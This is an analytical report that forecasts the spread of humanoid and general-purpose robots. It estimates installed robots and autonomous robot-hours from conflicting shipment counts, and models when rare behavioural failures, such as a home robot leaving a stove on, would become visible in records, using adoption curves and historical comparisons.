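# Forecasting the spread of general-purpose robots and when their rare failures become visible

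## What is being forecast, and when does a robot problem count as visible?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a car. Examples include robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, and humanoid robots that fold towels. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places the field where industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, overlap with AI agents such as chatbots and virtual assistants, which can reason but have no body. The paper also acknowledges that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent work apart from traditional robotics.

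General-purpose robots are designed to learn many tasks in ordinary surroundings, such as a kitchen or a stockroom, unlike older robots, which do one job in one place. Many are humanoid because homes and workplaces already fit the human body. This report forecasts how fast these robots will reach homes and workplaces, and how many must be in use before their rare failures show up in the records that regulators, hospitals and companies keep. If the robots spread quickly and the failures surface slowly, many people could be living with a defect before anyone identifies it. Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, the only AI-driven machines with public counts of both use and failures.

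### Programmed arms and learned policies

The standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. This definition is broad enough to include a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, an example from *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) survey for the research group Epoch AI. Engineers specify the movement and the arm repeats it. If the frame arrives ten centimetres to the left and no sensor catches the error, the arm welds where the joint should have been. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, by the International Federation of Robotics (2026), puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025. According to Rivière and Denain, the large majority of such machines follow scripted or remotely operated routines.

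A general-purpose robot runs on a learned policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses at each moment into its next movement. The policy is learned by training a neural network on examples, often recordings of people performing the task. The leading type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) explains that a VLA maps camera images, a spoken or written instruction and the robot's own state to control signals. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes an example that takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of the whole body, and outputs commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

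*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), describes a set-up in which the policy works in a loop. The network predicts a short run of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the network predicts again from fresh sensor readings. The loop need not contain any code for turning off a burner or stepping around a toddler. The robot's behavior in those situations comes from its training, so an engineer cannot find a missing case by reading the program.

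### How a robot with a good record comes to fail

Learned policies can run well for a long time. Rivière and Denain cite a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's machines then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial laundry clients in three months, and 99% were acceptable. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a Figure humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 operating hours. It worked behind extra safety barriers and partitions.

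These results depended partly on the surroundings. Rivière and Denain point out that a factory can fit its layout to the robot and keep it stable, while a home keeps changing. Every home also holds different objects in different places, and *π0.5* (2025), from another robot developer, Physical Intelligence, treats this variation as the central difficulty of the field. Figure tested its newer policy, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that the robots had never entered, and the robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying a living room, making a bed or folding towels. The scoring was strict, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026) from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, because the whole task had to succeed and a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. But the robots had already trained on those same three tasks elsewhere.

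This is partly because a network can get the right answer for the wrong reason. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took policies that did well on a standard set of simulated tasks and changed one thing at a time. The success rate of one policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. When the researchers changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the policies tended to continue with the original movement, because they had learned where the target usually stood. *LangForce* (2026) found the same kind of shortcut in training on recordings of real robots. A network that received images but no instructions imitated the recorded movements almost as closely as one that received both, presumably by relying on the lighting or the background, but it scored close to zero in simulated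 scenes that looked different.

Newer policies are more robust, but unevenly, so a good score under one kind of change is poor evidence of how a policy will handle another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, lost only 0.8 percentage points when the lighting changed. The paper's own model scored 88.1% with noisy images, the best of those compared, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

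Small errors can also build on each other. A slightly misplaced grip puts the arm in a position that the training examples hardly cover, so the next prediction is worse and the error grows. Agia adds that even a change in the surroundings that seems trivial to an observer may take a policy outside the range where it is reliable, and that the policy may then fail abruptly and without clear warning. On this view, no amount of training data removes the problem, because an open-ended world will eventually produce a situation that the policy mishandles.

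So a failure rate depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot, because it is how often a dangerous situation comes up multiplied by how often the robot mishandles it. If a situation arises once in 10,000 hours and the robot mishandles it every time, it would most likely never come up in a pilot as long as BMW's. Figure's robots failed 44% of trials across their three household tasks, and failures that frequent would be obvious by the end of a first afternoon. A maker will presumably fix most failures of that kind before selling robots in large numbers, but the rare ones will remain for customers to discover.

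### From robots in use to recorded failures

A behavioural failure is harmful or unsafe conduct caused by what the AI perceived or decided rather than by a broken part. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not recognise that the glass will slide off. If the robot drops the glass because a motor seizes, that is a hardware malfunction, which ordinary product testing is more likely to catch.

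How many behavioural failures end up on record depends on a short chain of quantities:

**expected recorded failures = robots in use × hours per robot × failure rate × reported share**

The figures in the table are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base (N) | robots in use at a given time | 10,000 |
| Hours per robot | working time of one robot in a year | 1,000 |
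| Exposure (E) | total use in which a failure could occur | 10 million robot-hours a year |
| Failure rate (λ) | expected failures of one kind per unit of exposure | 1 per million robot-hours |
| Reported share (r) | fraction of failures that reach a record someone can analyse | 1 in 10 |
| Growth rate (g) | continuous yearly growth rate of the installed base | 0.69, which means doubling every year |

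Ten thousand robots working 1,000 hours each in a year give 10 million robot-hours. At one failure per million hours, they average ten failures a year, of which one is recorded. A year with no recorded failures would not be unusual. If the number of robots in use doubles over the year, exposure comes to about 14.4 million robot-hours and the expected number of recorded failures to 1.4.

Each link is easy to get wrong. The installed base is smaller than the number of robots shipped if some sit in boxes or have already broken down. Exposure should leave out hours on the charger and, for behavioural failures, hours when a person is steering. The second exclusion matters for home robots because buyers of NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks, according to Salvador. The reported share may be the hardest to know, since it depends on how many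 failures nobody recorded.

The failure rate can also fall as robots learn from experience. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) roughly halved failures on its harder tasks by training on the robots' own experience. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a single policy, shared across a fleet, that reached 95% average success as experience accumulated. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots packing phones went from 79.2% success to 98.3%, which cut failures by a factor of about twelve. A fleet might therefore become safer as it grows.

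That helps with the failures that developers notice. But the phone-packing robots learned from outcomes that people had labelled as success or failure, and people could easily label it a success when a robot cooks a decent dinner but leaves the burner on. This kind of learning does little about harms that the labels don't capture. When it makes a failure rarer without eliminating it, the remaining cases take longer to show up, because halving the failure rate halves the expected number of records.

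### Four meanings of "visible"

A hypothetical example is a home robot that cooks and sometimes leaves the stove on. This is somewhat ahead of the technology. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still placed cooking simple meals at an early research stage and warned that the worst cooking failures carry real risk. The robot in this example checks the burner by looking at the control knob, and it can misjudge whether the burner is off when a dishcloth hangs over the knob. The example uses the figures in the table and assumes that there are 10,000 robots at first and that their number doubles every year.

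*The first event occurs.* A robot walks away from a lit burner. On these figures, the expected number of such events reaches one after about five weeks. The owner smells something, turns off the burner and thinks no more about it, so only that household knows about the failure.

*The first event is recorded.* If one failure in ten is recorded, the expected number of records reaches one after about nine months, when about 17,000 robots are in use. The record might be a fire brigade's report or a complaint to the manufacturer. It may well read "unattended cooking" and not mention a robot.

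*Someone recognises a pattern.* They compare several records and notice the same robot and the same dishcloth in each. If this takes three records, the expected wait is a little over a year and a half. By then about 31,000 robots are in use and the failure has happened about thirty times.

*A rate is shown to exceed a benchmark.* People leave stoves on too, so it is fair to ask whether the robot is any worse. Suppose people doing the same work leave a burner on once every two million hours, and the robot does so once every million, which is twice as often. If only three events are recorded in 30 million robot-hours, or one every ten million, the robot looks five times safer than a person. Anyone who compares these rates without knowing what share of failures is reported will wrongly conclude that the robot is safer. Even if every failure were recorded, a convincing comparison would take far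 more robot-hours than observing a first failure.

Events need not follow this order. An engineer with the robot's video log could trace the cause from a single event, and because every robot of that model runs the same policy, one well-understood case is enough to establish a pattern. An insurer might find that homes with robots have more kitchen fires long before anyone suspects dishcloths. People who disagree about whether a robot problem is "already visible" may mean different things by the phrase or have different access to the data.

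### Why the timing matters

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Its design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that late change is hard because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

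Robots fit this account only in part. A fleet that shares one policy can receive a new one as a software update, and retraining the stove robot to lift the dishcloth might cost about the same for a million machines as for a thousand. The dilemma applies when software cannot fix the problem. If the robot needs an extra sensor to tell whether a burner is hot, someone has to fit one to every machine, and with the installed base doubling yearly, each year of delay doubles the number of machines to refit. If the only safe course is to stop the robots from cooking, or to withdraw them, households lose help they have come to rely on, perhaps in caring for an elderly parent.

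The intervention window is the time between when a problem can be recognised and when deployment is too wide to change cheaply. When it opens depends on who is looking. In the stove example, it opens after about five weeks for a company that detects every event as it happens and can read the cause from its logs, but after more than a year and a half for a regulator who has to wait for three public records.

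## How many general-purpose robots are in use now, and for what work?

No one has counted the general-purpose robots in use. The nearest substitute is shipments of humanoids, which several market-research firms track. Their figures imply that roughly 57,000 had been shipped worldwide by the end of September 2026. Most of these robots perform for audiences, greet visitors, or are used in laboratories and in centres that collect training data. A few thousand probably do regular work. Probably no more than a few hundred attempt chores in private homes.

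The 57,000 is the sum of three figures. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). It counted 16,000 for the previous year, according to its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The other 3,000 or so date from 2024, a number derived from rival firm IDC's finding that shipments rose 508% to nearly 18,000 in 2025, as Tarre reports in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026).

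The total number of humanoids is an imperfect proxy for the number of general-purpose robots, because it includes machines that only replay a choreographed dance and leaves out robot arms that run on learned policies.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to over 40,000. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The highest count covers only China and comes from an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments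 top 40,000 units* (2026).

| Count, first half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,500 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

IDC counts fewer robots from the two largest makers than either of the other two firms does, but about twice as many from everyone else (the last column, calculated by subtraction). A plausible reason is the arrival of small, cheap humanoids. ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that, according to IDC, Chinese makers began selling such robots to individual consumers through online shops during this period. Koetsier adds that the average price of a humanoid in IDC's data fell from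 around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, which fits a shift towards smaller machines. If IDC had simply always used a broader definition, that would explain the gap less well, because its growth rate implies about 4,700 shipments in the first half of 2025, fewer than Smart Analytics Global's 5,100.

IDC counts machines with a human or half-human form, typically a torso, a head and two arms, and includes those on wheels. Counterpoint published its total without a definition, though its release discusses a wheeled two-armed robot from the Chinese maker Galbot. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, says it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. But CGTN (2026) reports that IDC credited AgiBot with 1,300 full-size robots that year. UBTECH and IDC presumably use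 different height cutoffs, or disagree about whether a full-size humanoid needs legs.

Counts of robots "shipped" are no clearer. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) summarises Unitree's listing prospectus, which shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year. All three numbers are defensible. The research firm Omdia's estimate of 4,200, reported by CGTN (2026) in January, was well below any of them. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia for a figure of over 5,000, so the firm had probably revised its estimate.

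Estimates of Tesla's humanoid robot numbers can depend on what is counted, because Tesla is its own customer. A robot that Tesla builds and then uses in its own factory may count as an installation but not as a shipment. For 2025, IDC placed Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, in internal testing, while Omdia put Tesla's shipments between 150 and 500. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint, which counted "installations" that year, gave Tesla nearly 5% of them, or close to 800 robots.

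The committee's 40,000 is the hardest figure to accept. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped between 13,600 and 16,700 robots, as the three research firms found, other Chinese makers would have to account for more than 23,000, at least twice as many as any of those firms counted for them. 廖 warns that the report did not disclose how it counted. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a second Chinese industry group put the total for the same six months at over 30,000. Counterpoint's series is the most useful here because its figures fall between those of the other two research firms and run to the end of September.

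### Who makes them and who buys them

By almost every count, Chinese companies make most humanoid robots and sell them mainly to Chinese customers. IDC attributes 95% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to Chinese makers and about 78% to Chinese buyers. Smart Analytics Global puts both shares higher, at more than 97% of supply and over 85% of demand, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. So between about 2,900 and 5,500 humanoids went to customers outside China in those six months. American makers shipped few robots in 2025. Figure, Agility Robotics and Apptronik each shipped tens, mostly for pilots, according to IDC.

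AgiBot and Unitree together made about 75% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count, but 55% of those in the third quarter. UBTECH's share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%. Those shares imply about 1,000 UBTECH robots in the first six months and more than 3,000 in the next three. Infox.ru links the rise to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

Most of the robots produced still go to research, education, performance and data collection. IDC put the combined share of research and education, performances and government data-collection centres at 83.8% in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026. At data-collection centres, people typically steer robots through everyday tasks to record training examples. Counterpoint puts entertainment, research and data production at just over 60%, service and guidance at 19%, manufacturing at 13%, and warehousing and logistics at 5%.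 Based on its total of 22,000 robots, about 4,200 are for shops, pharmacies and reception areas, 2,900 for factories and 1,100 for warehouses. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows.

Two other estimates are very different. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses. That label probably includes paid performances and rentals, because Unitree made 31% of the robots in the firm's count, and the firm describes research, education and performance as an important part of Unitree's business. Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Fang's estimate draws on visits to suppliers, who may know more about what buyers plan to do with the robots than about how the robots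 are eventually used.

### What the working robots do

The largest deployment with a published schedule is at Chimelong's Spaceship theme park in Hengqin, southern China. 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026) reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots started work there on 24 September. For eight hours a day, they guide visitors, play table tennis with them, serve in shops and put on shows. The article also describes 100 small AgiBot robots that greet customers and explain products for more than ten hours a day in the stores of the cookware brand Aishida. These figures seem to come from AgiBot, and the robots at the park had been working for six days when the article appeared.

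Agility's Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot that carries plastic crates called totes, has a longer record with far fewer robots. According to Nexithon Technologies, Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024 at a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO. Agility's slides list three robots there. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites. If the 300 robots at Chimelong keep to their schedule, they will pass that total in 27 days.

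Even Agility's record has gaps. The parts maker Schaeffler counts three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's slides show eight. Agility claims about 98% accuracy at GXO, but only for the time a robot is "on-task", and neither company has published how many totes a robot moves in an hour. According to Nexithon Technologies, no maker publishes the share of tasks that need a person's help. Agility had revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales in the first half of 2026. GXO's chief executive has acknowledged that its humanoids have not yet earned a return.

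Chinese factories have more robots, but less detail is available about their work. UBTECH recorded sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and teams of its Walker S have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. Counterpoint describes groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car components. In one factory trial that Nexithon Technologies cites, which covered only one eight-hour shift, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said in December that industrial and warehouse use was still mainly experimental. Galbot's pharmacy robots, which it runs with the delivery company Meituan, have moved from a pilot to regular operation.

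In October, Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that the number actually working was in the low thousands. According to Zhou, buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

### Homes and remote operators

1X's NEO, the most prominent humanoid for household chores, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and a buyer can reserve one for $200. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected it to reach American homes towards the end of 2026 (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) described NEO as shipping to homes in the United States, while *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still listed it as a pre-order. Neither October source is strong, and there seems to be no public count of deliveries. The first units may have arrived this autumn,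 but there is no sign yet of large numbers.

A person may also be controlling a NEO remotely while it works in someone's kitchen. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes the robot on sale as controlled by a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset, who sees through its cameras and moves its arms. Mielnik also expected the first NEOs to depend on operators, and raised concerns about privacy. Vargas writes in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that the robot's new hands can sense touch and control their force, but still need reliable autonomy before NEO can handle everyday chores.

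Remote operation makes a robot's reliability hard to judge, because its record reflects the operator's skill as well as its own. If an operator leaves a burner on, the mistake is little evidence about the robot's policy. If the policy is in control and an operator steps in just before it makes a mistake, the household sees a competent robot. Only the company knows how often operators step in.

Other companies are further from selling a household helper. Figure tested its robot in 30 homes that it rented, with a 56% success rate. Salvador reports that a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour succeeded only 9% of the time. Figure is still promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Tesla's Optimus was still in internal testing in 2025, according to IDC.

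Most of the humanoids that Chinese consumers have started to buy are a different kind of product from the NEO. IDC describes small, inexpensive models that offer companionship and lessons for children, and UBTECH has launched a brand called UWORLD for similar purposes. These robots may already far outnumber NEOs, but they have few chances to start a fire because they are small and mainly talk and gesture.

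Counterpoint's figures suggest a rough ceiling on the number of home robots. Its four groups of uses account for at least 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, which leaves no more than about 700 robots for all other uses, including homes. But Counterpoint may count some home robots as entertainment, and IDC seems to count small models that Counterpoint misses, so the number of home robots could be a few thousand if companion robots are included. A few hundred is a generous guess for robots that attempt chores.

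### From shipments to robot-hours

In this estimate, an autonomous robot-hour is an hour in which a robot acts on its surroundings under a learned policy while nobody steers it. Scripted dances therefore do not count. The estimate is a yearly rate as of the end of September 2026.

Of the 57,000 robots, an estimated 40,000 are used in research, performance and data collection, about 9,000 in shops, parks and other services, and about 8,000 in factories and warehouses. For 2026, this estimate applies Counterpoint's first-half shares to all nine months. For earlier years, it uses IDC's 83.8% share for research, performance and data collection, and splits the rest evenly between service and industry. Home robots are additional, with estimates of 50, 300 or 3,000, the highest of which includes small companions.

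Each cell in the table is the product of three assumptions: the number of robots in regular use, the hours per robot per year, and the share of those hours that is autonomous.

| Use | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, parks and services | 900 × 1,500 × 10% = 135,000 | 3,600 × 2,000 × 25% = 1.8 million | 7,200 × 3,000 × 50% = 10.8 million |
| Factories and warehouses | 800 × 1,000 × 25% = 200,000 | 2,400 × 1,500 × 50% = 1.8 million | 5,600 × 4,000 × 80% = 17.9 million |
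| Research, performance, data | none | 10,000 × 300 × 10% = 300,000 | 20,000 × 500 × 25% = 2.5 million |
| Homes | 50 × 200 × 10% = 1,000 | 300 × 500 × 30% = 45,000 | 3,000 × 1,000 × 50% = 1.5 million |
| **Total per year** | **about 0.3 million** | **about 4 million** | **about 33 million** |

The low case has 1,700 robots at work outside homes, which takes Zhou's "low thousands" almost literally. The high case assumes that most robots in services and industry work long hours. A service robot works 3,000 hours a year, close to the total if it kept the Chimelong schedule all year, and a factory robot works 4,000, which amounts to two shifts on 250 days. In the central case, a factory robot works slightly more hours in a year than Figure's humanoid did in its entire deployment at BMW. NEO's battery lasts about four hours, according to Mchunu, so even the high case of 1,000 hours a year for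 a home robot needs less than one charge a day.

If AgiBot's claims are accurate and its 400 park and shop robots keep to their schedules all year, they will be on duty for about 1.2 million hours, almost as long as all 900 service robots in the low case. The low case is therefore probably too low for hours on duty. It could still be right for autonomous hours, because a guide robot may spend most of its day standing, talking or following a script.

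The high estimate is almost a hundred times the low one, mostly because it is unclear how many robots are switched on and how often a person is steering them. The makers could answer both questions from their own logs. Disagreement over shipments explains little of the range, since replacing Counterpoint's count with IDC's or Smart Analytics Global's would change the total by perhaps a fifth.

### What a dancing robot can teach about a kitchen

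The estimate gives little weight to the largest group of robots because their hours contain few of the situations that matter in a home. A dancing robot, for example, may follow a fixed routine on a clear stage, with the audience at a distance. A thousand such shows would test its motors, battery and balance quite well, but would give almost no evidence of whether it can tell that a burner is lit under a dishcloth.

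Laboratory robots work with burners and dishcloths, but researchers stand beside them, reset the scene after each attempt and expect mistakes. They treat a dropped pan as a failed trial and would hardly call it an incident. The robot may also run a different experimental policy every week, so its total operating hours don't show how reliable any one policy is.

Some experience from elsewhere carries over to homes. A robot that falls on stage could also fall in a hallway, and the Chimelong robots work among crowds that presumably include many small children, which is useful evidence about moving safely near people. Such evidence is more relevant when the same policy runs in both places. But the robots have very little experience so far with cooking, medicines, stairs or a sleeping toddler at home. On the central estimate, home robots together work on their own for about 45,000 hours a year.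 At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million hours would occur about once every 22 years across all homes.

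## What can adoption curves say about the next ten years?

An adoption curve is a formula for how the number of users of a product changes over time. For a new product such as the humanoid robot, it can forecast the next two or three years fairly well if growth stays steady. It is a poor guide to the next ten because early sales contain almost no information about how many robots people will eventually want.

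### Three growth formulas

In exponential growth, the number of robots in use grows by the same factor every year:

**N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)**

N₀ is the number in use at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the growth rate (0.69 for yearly doubling). The formula puts no limit on growth, so it can only describe the early part of a product's life.

The logistic curve adds a ceiling, L, which is the number in use once the market is full:

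**dN/dt = g × N × (1 − N/L)**

The left side is the number of robots added per year. As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, the bracket is close to 1 while N is small compared with L, so the curve starts out almost exponential. Yearly additions peak when N reaches half of L and then shrink towards zero. Solving the equation for N gives:

**N(t) = L / (1 + (L/N₀ − 1) × e^(−gt))**

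Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, added a second reason to buy and tested the result on eleven products:

**dN/dt = (p + q × N/L) × (L − N)**

Here L − N is the number of customers who have not bought yet. Each year a fraction p of them buy independently of other customers. The remaining purchases come from imitation, which has strength q and grows with the share of the market that already owns the product. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with g = q. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found a value of p consistent with zero in one set of home-solar data, where the two models fitted equally well.

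*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a marketing reference, gives averages for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. With those values, a product reaches 1% of its market after about three and a half years, 10% after eight and 50% after twelve. The number of owners grows by 166% in the second year, 103% in the third, 84% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Growth slows that much while the product has reached only 2% of its market, because the independent buyers who arrive each year add a smaller percentage as the number of owners rises. The total number of humanoids shipped tripled in the first nine months of 2026, from about 19,000 to 57,000. That growth rate could fall a lot while the market is still far from full.

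### Two ceilings, one starting point

Suppose 50,000 robots are in use and the number initially doubles every year. The table compares exponential growth, which has no ceiling, with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 10 million robots and the other with a ceiling of 1 billion.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling of 1 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 386,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
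| 5 | 1.4 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 6.4 million | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 8.4 million | 49 million | 51 million |

One ceiling is a hundred times the other, yet after three years the two curves differ by about 3%. The research firms' counts of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by about 30%. A firm that always counted 30% too few robots could still measure growth correctly, but to tell the curves apart it would have to distinguish 96% growth in the installed base in the third year from 100%. A single large order, or a change in what counts as a humanoid, could easily hide that difference.

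By the fifth year the gap in growth is wider, with the lower-ceiling curve growing 86% and the other 100%. That difference might be noticeable, but a parts shortage, a recession or the ordinary Bass pattern could produce the same slowdown. The lower-ceiling curve reaches its halfway point between the seventh and eighth years, and the other reaches its own after fourteen.

### How well fitted curves have predicted

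Sandberg and colleagues trace the difficulty to the formula for any S-shaped curve, in which one part drives growth and another slows it. Early data are informative only about the first part. The real slowdown also may not follow a logistic curve. If growth stayed exponential until the market was half full and only then slowed, even perfect data from the early years would fit every possible ceiling equally well.

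A more realistic problem is that early buyers may differ from later ones. In a simulated epidemic in the same paper, two populations differed in immunity and incubation period. Two different sets of assumptions produced the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverged sharply. Humanoids may present a similar problem, since most still go to laboratories, shows and data-collection centres. Demand from a rental company that wants a dancing robot for a shop opening can't be used to predict whether a family will pay $20,000 for help with the laundry.

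The errors also tend to be underestimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and recommend treating them as a lower bound. In one of their examples, a July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. For humanoids, twice the current level would be about 114,000 robots, which shipments would pass within a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

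Tests on real products support the same conclusion. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted several models to early sales of home solar panels and compared their predictions with sales in later quarters. The Bass model's predictions were off by 47% on average, which the paper attributes to sales not yet having begun to follow an S-shape. The best model, which represented each household's choice between buying now and waiting, was off by 16%. Information about buyers' reasons therefore seems to have been more useful for prediction than the shape of the curve.

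A known ceiling would make the spread of humanoids much easier to forecast. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) could set its ceiling at the size of the whole car fleet, because an electric car usually replaces another car. Humanoids have no existing fleet to replace, and there is no proper count of them either. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) therefore assumed 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, and took the path between those points from a bank's forecast for the United States. An exponential curve through the same endpoints typically missed that path by a factor of about seven, and a logistic curve by a factor of about 1.6. Their own more flexible formula came closest, but this only shows that it can reproduce a forecast. They say the decisive test will be actual yearly counts.

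### How quickly earlier machines spread

Industrial robots were once almost exactly at the example's starting point. USITC, the US trade commission, put the number in operation in 1982 at about 50,000, excluding the Communist countries. By the end of 1993 there were about 610,000, according to figures from the United Nations and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in The Fountain, which means the number grew by about 25% a year. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* gives 743,000 for the end of 1999, so growth after 1993 averaged only about 3% a year.

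A logistic curve through those three counts levels off at about 760,000, but factories now have 5 million industrial robots. China accounted for 59% of the robots installed in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which sees no sign that long-term growth is ending. A single S-curve fits this history badly. Zaccone and colleagues mention models with two successive waves of growth, in which a new technology or market raises an earlier limit. These would fit better, but nobody could have predicted the second wave from the data available in 1999.

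Sales of household robots grew faster. In 2002, 33,000 domestic robots were sold, mostly for mowing lawns and cleaning windows, according to *UN Report Predicts Robot Sales Recovery* (2003). IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) reports that 32.7 million cleaning robots were shipped in 2025, nearly three-quarters of them robot vacuums. The two counts cover somewhat different products, but they imply that sales grew about 35% a year for 23 years.

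Growth figures for single years are less dependable. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that sales of consumer robots rose 37% to 34.2 million in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2024. But IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put 2024 sales at 20.1 million, which would make the growth 70%. IFR surveys a different sample of suppliers each year and strongly discourages comparisons between its reports.

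The next table shows how long products took to go from 1% to 10% of a market and from 10% to 50%. The dates for American cars and colour televisions are approximate. Cars went from about one for every hundred households in 1908 to one for every ten in 1915 and one for every two in 1923. Colour televisions reached the same levels around 1962, 1966 and 1972.

| Product | Share measured | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% |
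|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, doubling yearly at first | share of ceiling | 3.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Bass curve, average p and q | share of ceiling | 4.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Colour televisions, US | share of homes | about 4 years | about 6 years |
| Cars, US | cars per household | about 7 years | about 8 years |
| Robot vacuums, world | robots per household | probably still under way | not reached |
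| Industrial robots, world | robots per factory worker | still under way, at 1.5% | not reached |

If robot vacuums last about five years each, a rough estimate is that 100 million are in use, or one for every twenty of the world's roughly two billion households. *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea, the highest of any country.

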